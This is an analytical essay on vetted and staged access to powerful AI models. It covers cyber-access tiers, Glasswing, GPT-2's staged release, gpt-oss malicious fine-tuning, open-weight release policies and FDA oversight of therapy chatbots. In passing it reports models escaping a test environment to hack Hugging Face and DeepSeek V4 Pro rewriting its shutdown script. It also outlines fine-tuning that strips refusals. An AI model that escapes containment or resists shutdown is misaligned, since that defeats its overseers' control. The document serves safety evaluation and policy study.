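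Which restrictions OpenAI lifts depends on both the model and the tier. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer and stronger model, requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November for a limited number of Red customers, requires separate approval.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. A user asked for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner to detect the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for specialist testers, compromised a test server.

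Blue mainly removes the classifiers that screen requests but keeps the model's trained refusals. For Red, OpenAI trains separate models to refuse less. It tested them on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
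| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

These figures don't show how many false refusals the programme avoids. The test covers work that OpenAI intends for Red, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It also counts every completed request as a success, so a model that never refused anything would score 100 percent. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can let someone into another person's accounts. A thief and a tester with permission to simulate the theft could both ask for this tool, so OpenAI is relying heavily on having approved the right people when GPT-5.6-Cyber answers such a request.

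Some controls remain after approval. Users must make legal attestations and work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI monitors what they do and warns that its systems may still block or reroute requests that look risky or ambiguous. Organisations can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

Vetting the user does not prevent a model from going further than the user asked. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and code. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a simulation of that incident in training GPT-6 Cyber, to teach it which systems to leave alone. The company also added monitoring to detect when the model breaks rules.

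### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's standards before getting access, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expanding Mythos Access to 150 New Organizations*.

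By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked only 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reported that 90.6 percent of the checked flaws were real and 62.4 percent were confirmed as high or critical. The model had therefore overrated or wrongly flagged more than a third of them, but it had also found over a thousand confirmed serious flaws within weeks.

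The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unpatched, since publishing it would help attackers. But Anthropic could publish how many flaws each group of partners found and fixed, and how long the fixes took.

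### Vetting biologists

According to Anthropic, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. This access matters most for professional research that the public model still blocks.

Identity checks are probably less useful in biology than in security. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist working for one of those programmes could have a real degree, employer and laboratory. In security, a developer can ask for proof that the customer owns the system it wants to test. The nearest equivalent in biology may be approval of a specific project by the biosafety committee at the researcher's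 institution, although a state weapons programme could issue its own approval.

### An intrusion at Anthropic and lost accounts at OpenAI

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg story, which relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

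The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". No approved partner had to break a rule for this to happen, so an accurate record showing no violations by partners would not have revealed the intrusion.

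In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several approved users reported losing Daybreak Blue around 19 August without notice. One had gained access eight days earlier, and another had it for only a day. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) comes from a user who had been approved for more than a month. Support told this user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible, and support said it could not restore the old approval or change the new result. Others in the first thread wrote that the system locked them out after three failed attempts.

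SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers gave TechCrunch similar accounts. OpenAI paused some model training that same week over security worries, but SentiSense saw no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

OpenAI first blamed a technical issue, then said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed the affected accounts, and apologised for the error. The fault may have let in people who never properly qualified, in which case some of the later rejections may have been correct. Or OpenAI may have removed legitimate researchers and then given them no working way to appeal. OpenAI made people verify again, which fits the first explanation, but some people failed even though their identity documents had apparently passed, which fits the second. A count of wrong approvals and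 wrong removals would have shown which explanation was right.

### What a vetted group's record can support

Months of trouble-free use by vetted professionals give a developer very little evidence of how malicious strangers would use a model if it were released to everyone. Like a drug's clean record under prescription, the trouble-free record is partly a result of the restriction.

Suppose one person in 10,000 among the public would seriously misuse a model, and vetting keeps out 99 percent of such people. Then about one vetted user in a million would misuse it. If the developer admits 10,000 people, the chance that none of them does is

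(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

But if the developer then released the model to 10 million people, about 1,000 would misuse it. If misuse among the public were a hundred times rarer, the chance of a clean record would be 99.99 percent, so a clean record barely helps distinguish the two cases. Better vetting makes this problem worse because the approved group resembles the public even less.

Vetted use is much better evidence about benefits and false positives. A developer can run the public classifier on vetted users' requests without blocking anything, then have experts review the requests it would have blocked. Most of these users are legitimate, so most of those blocks would be mistakes. Professionals ask riskier-looking questions, so the measured false positive rate would probably overstate the rate for the general public, but the review would show which kinds of work the classifier gets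 wrong. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, so the review should have plenty of cases to examine.

Developers can also learn from accidents during vetted access what might go wrong in a wider release. If a model strays outside the systems that a careful professional told it to test, it may well do the same for an amateur who takes less care. Doctors likewise learn about a drug's side effects while it is still on prescription.

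Vetted access can also make a later release less dangerous, which years on prescription do not do for a drug. If defenders use a model to repair software before attackers get anything similar, the attackers will find fewer flaws. Finding flaws without patching them gives no such protection, so Schneier's complaint is relevant to whether a wider release is safe. OpenAI's later results look better in this respect. It said that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and Johnson reports that the owners patched them all. But these results appear to come from OpenAI's own work, so they show what the model can do rather than what its vetted customers achieved.

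Collecting evidence from vetted users also puts them at risk, because their sessions may contain a client's secrets or a flaw that nobody has fixed. In late October, OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then said that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Separating training from abuse prevention is sensible, but the first notice had put both in the same sentence, and defenders who don't trust OpenAI's promise may take their most sensitive work elsewhere.

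### Who gets to choose

These programmes let a company decide who can use its strongest model for defence. A business inside Glasswing could search its systems for vulnerabilities months before a competitor outside it. A researcher rejected by Daybreak can't find out which check they failed, because support staff will not discuss the details. Someone turned away by a pharmacist can try another pharmacy, but a rejected researcher may not find another model as good.

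OpenAI replies that it wants to admit as many defenders as it safely can. Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It also committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic says it wants to provide wide access safely, and that other organisations should apply what its partners have learned.

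This is partly true. When the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is safer, including people no company would have vetted. But that doesn't help a hospital whose weakness is in its own custom software. OpenAI's preference for applicants who can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly probably also favours large firms, which often already have the best security teams.

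Letting a government choose who gets access would not remove the objection. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June the Trump administration approved the customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A government, unlike a company, answers to its voters, but that accountability does not help a foreign hospital.

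Published rules would help whoever decides on access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that developers should assess the risk from each group of users and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. They also warn that a company may favour whatever arrangement brings in more paying customers. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, but The Next Web points out that OpenAI's safety framework sets limits according to what a model can do, not who may use it. In May, OpenAI wrote that it expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved, but it didn't say how good either would have to be.

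## Open model weights: releases that cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI could take Daybreak away from approved users without notice, and Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 user in a day, because both companies ran the models on computers they controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw access. The MHRA cleared domperidone from British pharmacies in 48 hours, but nobody can find every copy of a downloaded model, and anyone who has one can make more.

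Releasing the weights also removes the developer's other safeguards, since users can run the model without classifiers and train away its refusals. The developer can't see what people ask the model, so it has no logs to search for misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still reduce the risks at certain chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish.

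Developers sometimes lose the ability to withdraw a model earlier than they planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried to gather evidence between releases of GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would misuse the model, for example to write fake news, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Over nine months it then published the versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the last on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the stages left time to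 analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

In August, after publishing the third version, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest one within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change that plan. This was close to a stopping rule, although OpenAI didn't say how much misuse would stop the release.

OpenAI and its partners studied several things in the meantime, and OpenAI summarised the results when it published the full model:

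- **Credibility.** Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was, out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.
- **Deliberate misuse.** Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each.
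- **Detection.** OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. It considered this too low for the detector to work on its own.
- **Actual misuse.** OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI was right to be cautious about its GPT-2 detector. Like a safety classifier, it could be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the texts it flagged. If GPT-2 wrote 1 percent of all texts, and the detector caught 95 percent of those but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, people would have written 84 percent of the flagged texts.

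The credibility scores made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the version already out. But OpenAI had released that version itself, much as Anthropic's own earlier models later helped make Fable 5 look harmless. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version.

### Whether the absence of misuse was good evidence

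How much the lack of observed misuse should have reassured OpenAI depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it happened. If q is the initial probability that people are misusing a model and d is the chance that the developer would notice, then the probability after it has noticed nothing is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 50 percent, finding nothing lowers the probability of misuse to 9 percent when d is 90 percent, but only to 47 percent when d is 10 percent.

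For GPT-2, d was probably low because people ran the model on their own computers and the detector was not reliable enough to find its text among other text online. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

OpenAI may also have been looking for the wrong kinds of misuse. It later wrote that with GPT-3 and Codex, which it hosted itself, it had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and malware. The misuse it then found included spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies. If somebody had used a downloaded copy of GPT-2 to advertise a fake cure, OpenAI would have had little chance of finding out.

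Even a reliable finding about the smaller versions would have been limited evidence about the largest one, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent.

Publishing the full model still seems to have been reasonable, but mostly for other reasons. Other groups had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI noted that motivated people could build their own. People could also already do the main harm it feared by hand, though more slowly. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a test case. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that if a field has no historical examples of handling high-stakes research, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was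 warranted".

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two much more capable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). This time its researchers tried to misuse the models as badly as they could before release, rather than releasing a smaller version first to see what people would do with it.

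*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. The researchers therefore began by rewarding the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and practice at web research, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

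OpenAI compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

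The researchers compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models on biology tests: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Gpt-oss generally scored highest, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI had not given the Chinese models the same malicious training, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not show what it added beyond the open models attackers already had.

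The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might get further by adding back biology material OpenAI had filtered out. That filtering roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without it.

Although gpt-oss matches o3 in ability, the two do not carry the same risk. OpenAI can suspend an o3 user who asks for help with a pathogen, but it would never learn that a gpt-oss user had asked.

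### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an AI evaluation group) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the model had been weakest.

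METR (2025) published its own account 11 weeks after the release. Its review was deliberately narrow, as OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over this account.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had never published what score would make a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so METR had to take its word that they existed. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If "High" began slightly lower than OpenAI assumed, both o3 and a model close to it would have been above the threshold. The FDA also leaves some room for judgement about pass marks, but a company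 seeking to switch a drug to over-the-counter sale has to give the agency its targets.

The study found that gpt-oss appeared to be below "High" and that it added little to what people could already download. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it, though OpenAI says it also considered threat models and available safeguards. The study was still much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it didn't depend on noticing what strangers did in private.

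### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their strongest models, while Anthropic and OpenAI host theirs. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights 11 days later, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in August, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists a new open model from Alibaba in early December.

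DeepSeek commissioned an outside risk assessment of the 13 August version of V4 Pro, but the assessor, Concordia AI, did not publish it until 25 November, almost 15 weeks after the weights were released (Faisal, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, 2026). The assessment was fairly independent. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. According to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas tested.

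V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown program in 12 percent of scripted tests with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off. The 40 percent figure is the relevant one for people who download the model, because they get it without the filters. Concordia also tested the model as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs. Such tests cannot show what someone could achieve by retraining the model, which was the main question in OpenAI's study.

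On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for future releases. DeepSeek will compare each model with others separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The results determine what it must do before publishing the weights.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Requirements for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
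| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | An analysis of how close the model is to the company's limits, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | The same analysis, which must document a safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release with its service filters off and will decide on hosted and open release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Both policies are sensible, but switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the test doesn't cover the worst case unless DeepSeek also trains the refusals away. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its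 full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore have as much trouble checking an L3 decision as METR had with "High".

### When something similar is already downloadable

DeepSeek's L1 tier is based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. The argument is stronger for open weights than it was in the Fable 5 dispute, because some of the rival models Anthropic pointed to there were hosted, so their developers could still restrict them. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, keeping a second one private may not protect anyone.

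But the standard changes whenever someone publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot releases a better model tomorrow, a DeepSeek model that is in L2 today drops to L1, though it is no less dangerous than before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical risk without a clear jump from any single release, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will record both its marginal and cumulative contribution to each risk, and L2 and L3 also involve an absolute limit.

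Test scores can also miss part of what a release adds. A model that scores the same as an existing one still gives more people that ability if it runs on a cheaper computer or is easier to retrain.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, concluded that an open release of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, would have been more or less fine. By his account, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's hacking ability, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed."

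A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert also cites a test where the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

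Neither the quiet month nor Black October is strong evidence of how risky open weights are. Attackers may need more than a month to turn a new tool into an attack that somebody notices. Open weights may not have caused Black October, because hosted models also find flaws and many disclosures come from defenders.

### What openness gives people

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and let users keep their data under local control. These are substantial benefits. An independent researcher can retrain an open model to learn how its safeguards fail, which a hosted service rarely allows. A hospital can run an open model on patient records without sending those records to another company, and a security team can use one to study a client's unpatched flaw without showing it to OpenAI.

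Open weights also help companies that cannot afford to train a frontier model, and they limit what the owners of hosted models can charge. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap in AI capability with the United States. A narrower gap means more competition, though readers will differ on whether it is a benefit.

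Users get some benefit from a model that cannot be recalled. While Fable 5 was offline in June, a German business running its own copy of an open model would have lost nothing. Nor can any official restrict access to that model for its users, as Sebelius restricted teenagers' access to Plan B.

### Evidence that has to come first

The formula from the contraceptive and naloxone cases can show how much the lack of a recall raises the standard of proof. Suppose a model stays in use for L months. A relaxation that turns out well brings a benefit b each month, and one that turns out badly does net harm h each month. If the developer hosts the model and takes T months to notice the harm and restore the restriction, relaxing has the better expected result when the probability p that it turns out well satisfies

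p > hT / (hT + bL)

With open weights the harm lasts all L months, so the condition becomes

p > h / (h + b)

If h is nine times b, L is 24 months and T is 2 months, the developer should be at least 43 percent sure that the change is safe before relaxing restrictions on a hosted model, and 90 percent sure before publishing weights. To justify publishing at 43 percent, open weights would have to bring 12 times the monthly benefit of the hosted model. But the two thresholds are the same if nobody monitors the hosted model. The UK took about three years to act on domperidone, and at that pace the harm from a hosted model would also last the full 24 months.

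A developer can still get some evidence from real use before publishing the weights by hosting the model first, with logging, and studying what people try to do with it. Moonshot's 11 days were probably too few to learn much about rare misuse, and the Stable Diffusion leak shows that the developer has to guard the weights during this period. Hosted use can't show what people would do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would also need worst-case training, with pass marks published in advance.

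Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High". They expect safe releases will then require both new methods, such as making weights resist harmful retraining, and a society better prepared for attacks. Until such methods work, monitoring after a release can only inform decisions about later releases. If investigators trace any of October's break-ins to GLM-5.3, nobody will be able to withdraw it, but other developers could still decide not to publish a stronger model.

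## What regulators, laws and company policies ask for

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what it would take to move an AI product from prescription to over-the-counter sale. The agency's questions concerned a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression by talking with the patient as a therapist would. The committee's panel of outside experts included psychiatrists, cardiologists and a computer scientist.

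The FDA's (2025) discussion questions start with a scenario in which a doctor prescribes the chatbot to an adult with diagnosed depression who has refused ordinary therapy. The company then wants to sell it over the counter to people with a diagnosis. Next it wants the chatbot to diagnose depression without a clinician, and after that to diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The FDA also asked whether the panel's answers about the prescription version would change for patients aged 21 and under.

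### Evidence for the prescription version

The panel thought a prescribed chatbot could shorten waits and reach people who get no therapy now. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), it wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which mostly shows whether the chatbot is better than nothing. That is fair to ask of a product sold as therapy, but the patient in the scenario had refused therapy, so the realistic alternative may have been no treatment. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that the psychiatrist John Torous suggested other comparisons, such as a medicine, a walk, or a chatbot that talks about something non-medical. Comparing the therapy chatbot with a non-medical one would show whether the therapy itself helps or whether any friendly conversation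 would work as well.

Panel members also wanted to know how often the chatbot misses a sign that a patient is in danger. Anthropic did not publish this kind of figure, a false negative rate, when it narrowed Fable 5's biology block. Panel members also asked for measures of how well patients cope with daily life, alongside the usual symptom questionnaire, and for testing that begins with a clinician watching.

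The panel wanted the label to include a plain statement that the user is talking to an AI, a description of the product's purpose and limits, instructions for a crisis, and a warning about overuse. After launch, the company would have to watch for changes in performance as the underlying model is updated, overuse by patients, and gradual expansion into untested uses.

### Selling the therapist over the counter

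The panel judged all three over-the-counter proposals "significantly higher risk" than the prescription version. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, said the first proposal would make him "very nervous" and wanted to limit it to mild depression, for example by requiring a score below 10 on the standard questionnaire. But he doubted that a self-reported score could guarantee that someone's depression was mild.

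Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, made the most specific request for evidence. According to the transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he asked for trials showing that the chatbot works under a clinician's guidance, years of data on thousands of users, and an extremely good safety record. He wanted that much data because hundreds of thousands of people would use the chatbot once it was on open sale. The panel also discussed a trial to show that the chatbot works as well alone as with a human involved, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Such a trial would isolate the effect of removing the clinician, which Merck's statin studies did not do.

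Even a study of thousands of people might be too small to detect an increase in serious harm. It would need a comparison group because, as with domperidone, counting cases of harm alone would not show how many the product had caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5 percent of suitable patients would seriously harm themselves during a study without the chatbot, and that the chatbot raises this to 0.75 percent. The formula used earlier for a trial of ChatGPT's adult mode shows that each group would need about 15,600 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Among 300,000 users, the same increase would mean 750 more people harmed.

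The panel did not want to rely on buyers to judge whether the product was right for them. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, suggested that buyers scan proof of their diagnosis or that the diagnosing clinician set up the app. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, pointed out that relatives might use the same phone, and wanted strong evidence that the chatbot does not harm people without depression. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, brought up pseudoephedrine, which American pharmacists sell without a prescription but only after checking the buyer's identity.

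These checks resemble the extra conditions that the FDA's 2024 rule allows for nonprescription drugs. They would probably screen people better than a label, but requiring proof of diagnosis brings back the doctor's appointment that over-the-counter sale is supposed to remove, so people who can't get an appointment wouldn't benefit. The minutes list no label comprehension or self-selection study among the evidence the panel wanted, although the FDA usually uses such studies to find out whether an appointment is necessary.

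Panel members disagreed most about letting the chatbot make the diagnosis. Joyce Ho, the computer scientist, thought a randomised trial showing that it diagnosed as well as a human would probably be enough for that part. The psychiatrists were more doubtful. Goodman said there was no biological marker or other ground truth for depression, and that a clinician also has to rule out many other causes, such as thyroid disease. Omer Liran said no current system could do this. The panel wanted close agreement with clinicians, tested ways of ruling out other illnesses, and a mechanism to stop treatment when the software is unsure.

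It considered the proposal to treat several conditions the riskiest, because each added condition gives the software more ways to be wrong. Clarkson also worried that people with money would see human therapists while everyone else got a bot. That objection would apply even if every trial succeeded, though the people she was worried about often have no therapist now.

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said that when it came to minors the committee was "so concerned that we don't know what to say". The committee asked for large trials designed with child psychiatrists, separate versions for different ages, limits on use and continuous clinical oversight. Members were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version for minors.

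One speaker, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, wanted fewer barriers. He warned against prescription-only rules because people are already turning to general chatbots not designed for therapy. He reported that Therabot, a therapy chatbot his team built, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. But his team read every message in near real time during the trial and stepped in when necessary, so the result is better evidence for a supervised chatbot than for one sold for use without supervision.

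Jacobson's warning points to a large gap in the meeting's scope. Bhatt opened it by saying that it was not about general-purpose AI. The FDA's authority over software depends on what the maker intends it for. The panel could therefore ask for years of data about a product sold as a treatment for depression, while a person with depression can discuss the same feelings with a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells a wellbeing app, argued at the hearing that such products are low-risk and should not face heavy new rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of NCHR, which had also raised concerns about Opill, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A strict standard for products sold as therapy could push people towards wellbeing apps and general chatbots instead.

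### What the FDA has done since

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by late September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. But by then the agency had published a discussion paper, on 18 August, and set up a pilot that lets some companies treat patients before authorisation.

The FDA's discussion paper covers generative AI in all medical devices and proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require. But the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a launch in return for strong monitoring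 afterwards. Pamela Shaw proposed the same exchange for Opill, and the histories of domperidone and codeine suggest that it works only if someone acts on what the monitoring finds.

The paper is not even draft guidance. It contains 26 questions by one count (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

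The TEMPO pilot is more concrete. A company can offer an unauthorised device to Medicare patients under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA agrees not to enforce some of its usual requirements in the meantime. *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the FDA may ask applicants for performance goals, a statistical plan, a timetable for seeking authorisation and regular reports of harm. These are useful to fix in advance and provide much of the monitoring a reversal plan needs, but the FDA's description doesn't specify a result that would end a company's participation.

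In August the FDA admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, to a pilot, according to MedTech Dive. In Limbic's service, Unpacked, an AI voice agent gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, receives real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders.

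The best public evidence for Unpacked is a trial described in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. The trial randomly assigned 227 people to one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had given the therapy. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, Limbic's version scored 4.5, higher than both the ordinary models, at 3.2, and the human therapists. This is impressive for a single conversation, but the participants were volunteers who reported no risk of harming themselves, and the trial did not measure whether anyone recovered.

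Limbic also tested the part of its software that looks for messages suggesting suicide or abuse. It scored 0.69 on a measure called F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous messages that the software catches. A score of 0.69 could mean that the software catches 95 percent of dangerous messages and 46 percent of its alarms are false, or that it catches only 54 percent and 5 percent of its alarms are false. The first might be acceptable with a clinician on hand to dismiss false alarms, but the second would be worrying in a product sold for use without a clinician. The panel had asked for the false negative rate by itself, which would distinguish the two cases.

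TEMPO follows the panel's advice to start under supervision. It resembles vetted access more than over-the-counter sale, so a good result would support authorising Unpacked for use with a clinician but would be much weaker evidence for authorising it without one.

### When people use a chatbot that knows the answer

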